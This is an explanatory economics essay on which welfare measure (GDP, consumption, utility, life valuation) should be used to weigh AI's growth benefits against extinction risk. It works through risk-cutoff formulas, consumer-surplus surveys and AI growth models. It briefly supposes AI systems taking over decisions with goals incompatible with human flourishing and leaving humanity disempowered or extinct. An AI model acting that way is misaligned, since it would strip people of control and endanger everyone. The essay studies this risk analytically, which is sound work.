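# Which welfare measure should weigh AI's economic benefits against its catastrophic risks

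## What has to be compared, and the parts of the calculation

Governments judge roads, medicines and safety rules by cost-benefit analysis, which lists a decision's effects on people, expresses them all in one unit, and adds them up. A small group of economists now applies this method to advanced artificial intelligence, where two effects dominate the sum. AI may make economies grow much faster than they ever have, and it may kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. The benefit is usually given as a growth rate and the harm as a probability, so economists who want to compare them have to choose a welfare measure, which is the quantity that the calculation adds up. It might be a country's output, what its people consume, the good that this consumption does them, the years they live, or how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Depending on the measure,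 the same project can be worth a very large risk of extinction or hardly any.

The possible outcomes differ greatly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. If such machines take over the important decisions and their goals are compatible with human flourishing, the economy runs without human labor and grows as fast as its computing hardware does. If their goals are not compatible, people may die out at once, die out later, or live on with no say in anything that matters. The paper collects estimates of the chance of a bad outcome, which range from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field) to above 95 percent (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely they thought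 "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was. Among 1,321 respondents, the median answer was 5 percent, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Large economic gains and catastrophic risk may also occur together. Jones (2023) observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Expecting AI to stay weak is therefore a reason to doubt the large gains as well as the danger.

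In September 2026 discussion of the problem spread beyond economics journals. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, described AI risk as a national issue in the United States and listed the groups that oppose a slowdown, starting with the Trump administration, which fears it would hurt economic growth. The economist Justin Wolfers then published two essays in the newsletter Platypus Economics. The first, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, went through costs, benefits and utility functions. Wolfers later retold its argument in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (2026), using airbags as an analogy. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. US agencies value each life saved at $10 million, based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, so the benefit is $50 billion. The same reasoning, which Wolfers takes from Jones,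 supports spending at least 1 percent of US output, more than $300 billion a year, on AI safety.

In the second essay, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) reckons that current investment in AI amounts to a year or two of economic growth, while the possible gains and losses from far stronger AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Wolfers offers the latter figures as an order-of-magnitude guess. Asked how society should share the gains, Wolfers replies that "should" takes the matter out of economics and into ethics. But calculating the total to be shared already requires ethical judgments. Someone has to decide whether a dollar counts the same in a rich and a poor household, whether people not yet born count, and what to subtract when nobody is left to hold dollars.

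### From output to one number

Most calculations of this kind pass through the same six steps, and each step requires a choice.

The first quantity is output, which gross domestic product (GDP) measures as the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Economists who use GDP have to decide what counts as output and what price to give it, which is hard for unpaid work, free software and damage that nobody pays for.

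People do not enjoy all of that output. *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk on the forum LessWrong, gives the textbook division of output into investment, government spending, and consumption, which is the goods and services that households use. The choice here concerns how much of the new output reaches people, and which people. A fully automated economy could put most of its output into more computers and robots, and GDP would then rise sharply while consumption barely changed.

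Utility measures how good a given level of consumption is for the person who has it. The main choice is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which is called curvature and written γ. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones explains that another thousand dollars means a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one. An economist can also include other things in utility, such as health or free time.

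The next part is the social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's situation, now and later, into one number. A planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for everyone, can use that number to rank policies. The simplest rule adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. Other rules give more weight to the worst off, or leave out people who do not yet exist.

A planner who sums utility over time has to decide how much weight to give later years. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which the planner discounts future utility only because it comes later. At 1 percent a year, utility a century away keeps 37 percent of its weight, and at 5 percent it keeps less than 1 percent.

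Last, the planner averages over outcomes by calculating an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. A one-in-ten chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, for example, has an expected value of 10. This step needs probabilities, and for AI nobody can get them from a record of past cases. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh grants that expected values are hard to apply when the probabilities are unknown, but argues that without cost-benefit analysis economists would have no disciplined way to assess a loss as large as human extinction.

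Averaging is also a moral choice. Jones points out that it treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. In the second case, 800 million of the 8 billion people alive would die, but humanity would survive. Many people think the first case is worse, and a planner who agrees can't rely on the average alone.

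In symbols, the steps from consumption onward fit on one line:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) · S(t) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, u converts it into utility, N(t) is the number of people, and e^(−ρt) is the weight on later years. S(t) equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterward. The integral sums over time from today onward, and E takes the average over outcomes. The Australian Treasury lecture uses the same expression without N(t). Growiec and Prettner replace S(t) with the probability that humanity survives to time t, which lets them study an AI that becomes dangerous years after it takes over.

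The survival term, S(t), distinguishes extinction from other catastrophes. In a war or a pandemic, consumption falls and many people die, but the survivors rebuild. If humanity goes extinct, S(t) falls to 0 and all later years drop out of the sum. Permanent disempowerment is an intermediate case, in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. Growiec and Prettner, like the survey of AI researchers, class it with extinction as an existential risk. In the formula, however, disempowerment leaves S(t) at 1 and keeps utility permanently low.

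### The largest risk worth taking

Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a planner would tolerate for growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate that risk. Wolfers's airbag argument concerns the second question. The first is easier to work through because it requires only comparing two totals.

Consider an AI project that permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by ten but has a one-time probability p of killing everyone at the start. A tenfold rise is large but has precedents, since Jones notes that US GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Such a rise takes about 115 years at the 2 percent annual growth the US has averaged, and 23 years at the 10 percent Jones imagines for AI.

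Let W₀ be welfare without the project and W₁ welfare if the project succeeds, and let death count as zero. Going ahead then has an expected welfare of

(1 − p) × W₁ + p × 0 = (1 − p) × W₁

and the planner should go ahead if this is more than W₀. The two are equal at

p* = 1 − W₀/W₁

which is the risk cutoff, the largest one-off chance of extinction at which the project is still worth it. Jones uses this formula in the working paper that became *The AI Dilemma* (2024), with growth and death rates in place of the fixed tenfold gain. Only the ratio of the two totals matters. A project that doubles welfare has a cutoff of 50 percent, and one that adds a tenth to it has a cutoff of 9 percent.

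In most of economics, a constant added to everyone's utility drops out of every comparison, but in this formula it does not, because death is set at zero. If being alive has value apart from what people consume, that value is added to both W₀ and W₁, which moves the ratio toward 1 and lowers the cutoff. The planner therefore needs a zero point, the level of consumption or well-being at which living is no better than being dead.

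Assigning zero welfare to failure also restricts the formula to extinction. If failure leaves people alive with welfare W_D, the cutoff becomes (W₁ − W₀)/(W₁ − W_D). Suppose present welfare is 1 and success raises it to 10. The cutoff for extinction is then 90 percent. It rises to 95 percent if failure permanently halves present welfare, because some welfare is better than none, and falls to 45 percent if failure leaves people as far below zero as success would put them above it. Disempowerment can therefore be milder than extinction or much worse, and using a single probability for both hides the difference.

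Now take consumption itself as the welfare measure, so that a dollar always counts as a dollar. Jones puts US consumption per person at about $40,000 a year. The project raises it to $400,000, and the cutoff is

p* = 1 − 40,000/400,000 = 90 percent

If there is an 89 percent chance that all 8 billion people die, expected consumption is 11 percent of $400,000, or $44,000. That is still 10 percent more than people have today, so a planner who maximizes expected consumption accepts the gamble.

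Counting future generations does not change the cutoff in this case. Leigh stresses that extinction would destroy a future that might hold trillions of people, but the tenfold gain also lasts as long as humanity does and reaches everyone who is ever born. W₁ is therefore ten times W₀ for any population and any discount rate under which the totals are finite.

With a cutoff of 90 percent, most of the dispute about the probability of disaster would not affect the decision. The project would pass at the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent and at Hinton's 50 percent, and of the three named estimates would fail only at Yudkowsky's. The decision would depend on how that dispute was resolved if the cutoff were a few percent.

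Few people would accept a risk anywhere near 90 percent. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would refuse even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. The benefit was not a tenfold income and the harm was not explicitly extinction, so the answers do not give a cutoff for the project above. Still, differences in wording cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 1 and 90 percent.

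The survey also found that 80 percent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Suppose that the catastrophe is extinction, that advanced AI otherwise brings the tenfold gain, and that the discount rate is 1 percent a year. Going ahead at once is then worth 9.5 times present welfare, compared with 9.1 times for waiting. Measured by consumption, the delay most respondents favor is a mistake at any discount rate above about half a percent.

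Most of the problem comes from two omissions. First, the calculation counts the tenth $40,000 as much as the first, though the first buys food and shelter and the tenth buys things that people now do without. Second, it treats a person's death as the loss of only what that person would have consumed. People's spending on safety shows that they do not value their own lives that way. Correcting either omission lowers the cutoff. Correcting a third would raise it, because an AI that brought such wealth might also cure diseases, and longer lives would increase W₁. The calculation also assumes a single chance to accept or reject the technology, whereas Jones notes that it may be best to wait while research makes it safer.

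Using GDP in place of consumption repairs none of this. If output and consumption both rise tenfold, the cutoff is again 90 percent.

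## What GDP records of AI's benefits and harms

Forecasts of AI's economic benefits are usually expressed as GDP growth rates, so cost-benefit calculations tend to start with GDP even if the economist would prefer another measure. The way statisticians calculate GDP determines how much of AI's effect on people's lives it includes.

The method dates from the Great Depression. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, describes its origin in *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). In 1932, Senator Robert La Follette believed that more federal spending would help end the slump, but no one was collecting enough information to decide where the money should go. The Senate asked for estimates of national income, and the economist Simon Kuznets led the work. In *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), he added up the market value of a year's goods and services and subtracted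 the value of the materials and equipment that went into making them. The total fell by 53 percent between 1929 and 1932.

Some of that drop came from falling prices. To find the change in quantities, statisticians divide the dollar total by a price index, called the deflator. Wholesale prices fell by 32 percent over the same years, and Kuznets estimated that production had shrunk by 30 to 40 percent. Real GDP still depends on this step, so any improvement in what people get for their money that is missing from the price index is also missing from real GDP.

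Unlike Kuznets's total, GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Statisticians often calculate it from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

GDP counts only final purchases. If a law firm subscribes to a chatbot, the subscription is an input that enters GDP through the fees the firm's clients pay. GDP subtracts imports because its other terms include foreign goods. Convention partly determines what counts as production. GDP includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves but leaves out unpaid housework and child care. Oulton (2019), in *GDP is a measure of output, not welfare*, calls this boundary somewhat arbitrary.

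Kuznets did not offer the figure as a measure of welfare. PRIME's *GDP*, an essay on the origins of the statistic, quotes his warning to the Senate against concluding from a 30 percent fall in national income that the nation was 30 percent worse off. National accountants have kept to this position. The 2008 edition of their international rulebook, which *Measuring Economic Welfare* cites, "makes no claim" that GDP measures welfare.

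### Benefits without a price

Many people use AI chatbots without paying. National accountants value a product at its price, so a free answer to a medical question adds nothing to consumption, however useful it is. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its user and what the user pays. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending GDP to include the benefits of free and new goods.

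One objection is that advertising funds free services and is already counted in the national accounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that advertisers pay for the number of people who view a page, regardless of how much those people benefit from it, and that Wikipedia carries no advertising.

Improvements in quality cause a similar problem. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 smartphone that does both jobs equally well. Measured GDP falls by $200, although the buyer has everything they had before and an extra $200. If they spend the $200 on something else, GDP still shows no gain. In principle, the deflator should correct this by treating a better phone at the same price as a price cut, but US statisticians began making this adjustment for smartphones only in January 2018. The usual method estimates what each feature of a product is worth, and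 it works badly when the features keep changing, as they do in AI models. New goods are even harder to adjust for because they have no earlier price.

GDP-B values a free service by how much money people would want for giving it up. In 2016 and 2017, researchers offered 2,885 US Facebook users a choice between keeping the service and giving it up for a month for between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice of one participant in every 200 and checked online that those who took the money stayed away, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Half the users would have left for $42.17 or less. Multiplied by 12 months and 202 million US users, that comes to $102 billion a year, and including it raises average annual growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.05 percentage points.

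A second calculation, which also estimates the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook, gives 0.11 points, but this result depends heavily on which answers are used to estimate that price. The researchers left out the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including them would have raised Facebook's contribution to welfare from $231 billion to just over $1 trillion.

They also asked 213 Dutch students how much they would need to be paid to give up their smartphone cameras for a month, and taped over the lenses of some students whose bids succeeded. The median valuation was €68 for the month, while a smartphone camera costs $20 to $35 to make.

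Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to AI in a *Wall Street Journal* article of August 2025. They estimated that Americans received $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion from it in the US, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They calculated the $97 billion by multiplying an average valuation of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months. That is 0.33 percent of US GDP, according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics.

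Accounts of the survey behind the $98 differ. A slide presentation by Collis describes a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), the fuller paper that followed, mentions only 502 respondents for that period, with a median valuation of 52 cents. It dates the $98 to July 2025.

The 2026 paper compares two larger surveys, of 1,491 AI users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a given sum, one of seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the answers to estimate the share of users who would keep access at each price. The area under the resulting curve is the mean valuation.

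| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

In the latest update, *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, or about 0.6 percent of US GDP. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

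These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. Half of those surveyed in March would have given up AI for a month for less than $12, while 12 percent would have refused $500. If everyone valued the tools at the median, the annual surplus would be $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published figure. The mean is the right basis for a total, but here it depends on how seriously the keenest users took the offer, which was hypothetical, unlike the one made to Facebook users. The mean could also be too low, because the researchers counted no valuation above $500.

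The question also concerns one person giving up AI while everybody else keeps it. An employee may want a large sum because colleagues who kept AI would pull ahead, but that loss would disappear if they all gave it up together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they leave out wider effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Faster scientific discovery may turn out to be AI's largest benefit, and a survey of chatbot users can't measure its value.

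### Output that does people no good

GDP barely counts free AI services, but it does count what companies spend on building AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) describes a boom in hardware, software, research and data centers that was already affecting US output in 2025.

Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to US growth differ widely. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports three. The Harvard economist Jason Furman found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at the St. Louis Fed put AI-related investment at 39 percent of growth in the third quarter. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year.

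The periods and categories differ, but imports probably explain much of the gap. GDP counts an imported server as investment and then subtracts it as an import, so buying one leaves the total unchanged. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) adds that the official accounts have no category for AI, so economists must infer its contribution from broader categories.

Even a correct figure for AI investment would not measure benefit. People gain from a data center when they use its services, which may happen years after construction or not at all. A planner who adds up GDP year by year counts both the construction and the services households later buy, although only the services benefit anyone. Replacement spending adds to the overcount. A company that owns $100 billion of chips that last five years has to spend $20 billion a year to maintain its stock, and GDP counts that spending as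 output.

Other spending only protects people from harm. If AI helps criminals break into bank accounts and households pay for better security, GDP rises, even though the households are at best as safe as before. Nguyen points out that accidents and natural disasters can also raise GDP, through spending on repairs and cleanup.

GDP also counts products that hurt people, as long as they are legal and someone pays for them. Copeland (1937), in *Concepts of National Income*, objected that Kuznets's method treated monopolies and "shyster lawyers" as contributing as much to the nation as they took from it. In a reply printed with the paper, Kuznets agreed that a better gauge would subtract "dis-service", and proposed removing armaments, most advertising, much financial speculation and the costs of city life for people who have to earn a living there. AI creates new candidates for removal, such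 as software for manipulating customers. The economist Daron Acemoglu has built a growth model in which harmful AI tasks raise output but lower welfare.

GDP-B does not solve this problem. Someone who cannot stop using an app may demand a high price for giving it up, and GDP-B would count the whole sum as a benefit.

Errors of this kind have little effect on the risk cutoff for the project that multiplies consumption by ten. If GDP shows a tenfold gain but the true gain is twentyfold, because GDP misses free services and better quality, the cutoff rises from 90 to 95 percent. If half the measured level is waste and the true gain is only fivefold, it falls to 80 percent. The cutoff is more sensitive to these errors when the gain is smaller. If only half of a 10 percent rise in consumption is real, it drops from 9 percent to just under 5 percent.

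Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who studies economic measurement, makes a different criticism. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (December 2026), she discusses Anthropic's scenarios for US growth, which range from 2.4 percent a year to an "extreme" 15.4 percent accompanied by 12 percent unemployment. She complains that studies like these estimate how much AI could raise productivity, but few address what the higher productivity would be for. In her view, a product has economic value because it meets a human need, whatever the technology behind it can do.

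Coyle also argues that the most useful technologies end up as a small part of the economy. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation now makes up about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while people spend relatively more on things that machines can't make abundant, such as human relationships and handmade goods.

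A product's share of GDP is a poor measure of its importance. Britain would lose far more than 2 percent of its output if the electricity went off for good. Coyle's argument is less secure as a forecast, because it relies on people continuing to want things that AI cannot supply cheaply, and nobody knows what share of their spending will go to those things. But her first question applies to any growth forecast in a cost-benefit calculation. Even if output is forecast to grow by 15 percent a year, a planner still has to find out what the additional output consists of and who wants it.

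### How deaths enter GDP

GDP per head is an average over the people who are alive. Suppose a catastrophe kills half the population but leaves every factory and computer intact. In a standard model of production, in which labor earns two-thirds of income, output falls by 37 percent. Half as many people share that output, so GDP per head rises by 26 percent. If everyone dies, GDP per head is undefined, because both output and population are zero.

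When workers die, total GDP falls by the amount they would have produced, so a planner could value a risk of death by the expected loss of output. US GDP per person is roughly $85,000 a year. At that rate, someone with forty working years ahead would produce about $3.4 million, and a 1 percent risk of their death would be valued at $34,000.

US agencies value each life saved at $10 million, a figure known as the value of a statistical life (VSL), so they would put the cost of a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000, about three times the loss of output. Discounting widens the gap. At 3 percent a year, forty years of output are worth just under $2 million today, so a 1 percent risk of losing that output costs less than $20,000.

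Valuing deaths by lost output also gives strange results for some groups. Retired people and full-time parents produce nothing that GDP includes, so their deaths would count as no loss.

A 1 percent risk of death for the roughly 340 million people in the United States costs $11.6 trillion when measured by lost output and $34 trillion at the official VSL. An AI project that brought Americans $20 trillion in benefits and a 1 percent chance of killing them all would be worthwhile by the first measure but not by the second. How lives are valued matters more here than a modest error in measuring the benefits. Applying the VSL to a risk this large is a stretch, though, because the evidence behind it comes from much smaller risks.

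### The case for GDP

GDP is still used partly because statisticians can measure it. They publish it often and as a single figure, which makes it very easy to communicate, as Carnegie UK's *A critical assessment of GDP as a measure of economic performance* (2024) acknowledges despite its criticism of the measure. Shared rules also make the results comparable between countries. A draft chapter for the 2025 edition of those rules, the UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, credits them with establishing "credible, comparable and authoritative measures of economic activity".

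The alternatives to GDP require more judgment. IZA World of Labor, which publishes research summaries for policymakers, describes GDP as neutral because it counts whatever people produce and sell, including weapons. To remove harmful output, someone has to decide what is harmful, and Kuznets accepted that removing it would mean adopting a different idea of productivity. Someone also has to choose the weights in a composite index of well-being. Consumer surplus avoids some of these judgments, but one estimate falls from $172 billion to $16 billion when the median replaces the mean, which would make it a poor target for economic policy.

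Countries with higher GDP per head also tend to have other things people value, such as longer life expectancy, lower infant mortality and less inequality. If AI adds a percentage point to growth over the next few years and there is no catastrophe, GDP will probably be a fair first guide to whether people are better off. But it is poorly suited to weighing a risk of extinction, because these correlations come entirely from countries that survived.

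A planner can also use measures from the national accounts other than GDP. The UN chapter recommends looking at household consumption, disposable income and their distribution, which statisticians can compile under the same rules. Household consumption is the most useful of these for weighing AI's risks, because the welfare formula starts from it.

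## What AI growth models report

Economists forecast AI's effect on growth by modeling how machines assist or replace workers and calculating the effect on output. Their results differ by a factor of about a hundred. In the compilation *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), economists at the European Central Bank expect AI to add 0.29 percent a year, while the research organization Epoch AI expects 30 percent. A planner who uses such a forecast to calculate W₁, the welfare that a successful project brings, needs to know which quantity the model reports and whether it allows for catastrophe.

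### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published a model of the US economy up to 2030, described in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Charles Jones, whose work on extinction risk supplied the cutoff formula, is on the team that built the model at Anthropic, an AI developer. The paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's.

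The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. For each scenario, the economists choose the share of workers' tasks that AI can do by 2030, how often people use it for them, and how much more productive the work becomes. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can do 30 percent of tasks and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it takes part in 12 percent of all work. That work becomes 57 percent more productive, or 0.45 in the logarithms the model uses. Labor earns 60 percent of income, so productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly

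0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent

The full model gives 3.1 percent. Higher productivity raises the return on capital and attracts investment, which leaves the capital stock 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. Together, the higher productivity and the larger capital stock raise GDP by 8.3 percent.

Who gains depends on other inputs, including the share of AI use that replaces workers instead of assisting them, the number of new tasks that appear for people, and how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. The model exposes only "cognitive" workers to AI, those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, who make up 62 percent of employment.

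| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
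| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when AI took part in an estimated 1.4 percent of work, according to the paper. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario.

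Faster research contributes little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030, because physical work such as running experiments holds research back. The paper calls this a likely lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. It also omits rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason the model stops at 2030.

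The model has no utility function, and the paper lists catastrophic risk first among its omissions. A planner could still put the model's results into the cutoff formula by assuming that consumption rises permanently by the same percentage as GDP. The largest acceptable chance of extinction is then 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 7.7 percent in the substantial scenario and 24 percent in the extreme scenario. The median AI researcher put the risk at 5 percent, which exceeds the cutoff only in the modest scenario.

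However, the danger is unlikely to be the same in all three scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Many people who worry about extinction have that kind of AI in mind.

The assumption about consumption is also doubtful. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the addition is worth about two years of GDP. Even if output had jumped by the full 32 percent in mid-2026, the extra output up to 2030 would total little more than one year's GDP. To fund this investment, Americans would have to consume less for a while or borrow from abroad, which would give foreign lenders part of the gain. The model does not include decisions about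 saving, so it cannot be used to tell which would happen.

### GATE and the utility inside it

Epoch AI's model does include those decisions. *GATE* (2025) calls it an integrated assessment model, a term borrowed from models that link the economy to the climate. Epoch AI's model links the world economy to AI development.

An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware, and research into better chips and software. Spending on hardware and research produces "effective compute", the number of calculations available to AI developers, adjusted for improvements in software. Training larger AI systems increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and running the systems supplies "digital workers" to do them. Digital workers, people and capital then produce the next year's output.

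The planner makes these choices to maximize

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · (c(t)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) dt

where c is consumption per person, n is population growth, γ is curvature (η in the paper) and β is the discount rate. The default values are 1.45 for γ and 5 percent for β.

The choice of 5 percent seems to rest on confusing a discount rate for consumption with one for utility. The paper supports it with the rates of 3 to 7 percent that rich countries apply to future consumption, which are partly based on the expectation that people will be richer later. GATE applies the 5 percent to utility, where γ already accounts for greater wealth. At 2 percent growth, the equivalent rate for consumption is 5 + 1.45 × 2 = 7.9 percent, which is above the range the paper cites.

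GATE's utility function also has no meaningful zero point. The "−1" in the formula does no harm in a model where nobody can die out, but it matters when the formula is used to weigh extinction. For the project that multiplies consumption by ten, the acceptable risk depends on the unit of consumption. If one unit is what a person consumes today, present utility is zero and the project is worth any risk short of certain death. If one unit is a dollar and people consume $40,000 a year, the cutoff is about half a percent. Nothing in GATE favors either answer.

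In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who cannot change jobs. The world economy still grew by 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated. They do not take the numbers literally, and call the default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, also advises against reading its output as precise predictions.

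The planner in GATE also invests far more in AI than anyone does in reality. The optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate project, among the largest announced, was a commitment of $500 billion. The optimal investment is so large because full automation would let AI do the work of the world's workers, who earn about $50 trillion a year.

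But GATE ignores the chance that people lose control of AI or that everyone dies, as the blog post *On not feeling the AGI* objects. Users can limit the size of training runs to imitate regulation, but in the standard version such a limit can never raise the planner's welfare, because the model includes no danger for it to reduce. The $25 trillion is therefore the right investment only if the risk is zero. Potlogea and Ho accept that their case for more investment has to be weighed against AI's harmful side effects, which GATE leaves its users to account for.

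### Weak links

Many economists think growth this fast is unlikely because some tasks will be hard to automate. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), Jones compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

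The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, tasks mostly need each other. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of all spending become free and unlimited while everything else stays fixed. Output is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, making tasks worth a share s of spending free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Free tasks worth half of all spending would double output. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over tasks worth 90 percent of spending, or 99.9 percent at σ = 0.25. New investment and workers moving to the remaining tasks would add to these gains, which is how GDP can rise by 32 percent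 in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since the 1950s and use the results to simulate the future. In one case, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their fastest case, every automated task improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. A critic in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

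Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes Jones's view that AI will add only modestly to growth for the next decade or two. Jones does not rule out an acceleration, but he expects the large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

In the working-paper version of the essay, Jones adds that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits, because damaging one link can do great harm. For example, someone with an AI that is superhuman only at writing software could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

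This timing matters to a planner who discounts the future. Suppose the entire risk comes at the start but the tenfold rise in consumption comes 30 years later. With consumption as the welfare measure and GATE's discount rate of 5 percent, the risk cutoff falls from 90 to 67 percent. With a discount rate of 1 percent, it falls only to 87 percent.

### Four percent or thirty

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not", although they call themselves extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do. They consider 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend first thinking about how rich people will be at the end of the period, and then choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, and 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten.

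The conversion to levels also helps in calculating a risk cutoff. At the usual 2 percent growth rate, the economy would have grown by 35 percent in those 15 years without AI, so if consumption doubles, AI contributes a gain of only 49 percent. If that gain were immediate and permanent, the cutoff would be 33 percent, not the 50 percent that a doubling seems to justify.

Moll and Imas agree that standard theory permits explosive growth. In an ordinary economy, companies can build more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less than the one before. If AI can do the work, companies can add labor as well as machines, and this limit on growth disappears. Potlogea and Ho base their argument on the same reasoning.

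The dispute concerns how many conditions the real world would have to meet. Moll and Imas say automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on what it produces, and firms would need customers who could afford the output. AI would also have to speed up research enormously without causing cyberattacks that destroy economic value. Cyberattacks are the only direct harm from AI on this list, which includes them because they would slow growth. The two economists have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

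GATE and the Anthropic Institute's model are more alike than their headline results. Their elasticities are similar, at about 0.6 and 0.5. When AI is involved in about 30 percent of tasks, growth is above 20 percent in GATE and about 15 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. The models differ mainly in how soon AI does that much work, which can't be determined from economic theory or past growth.

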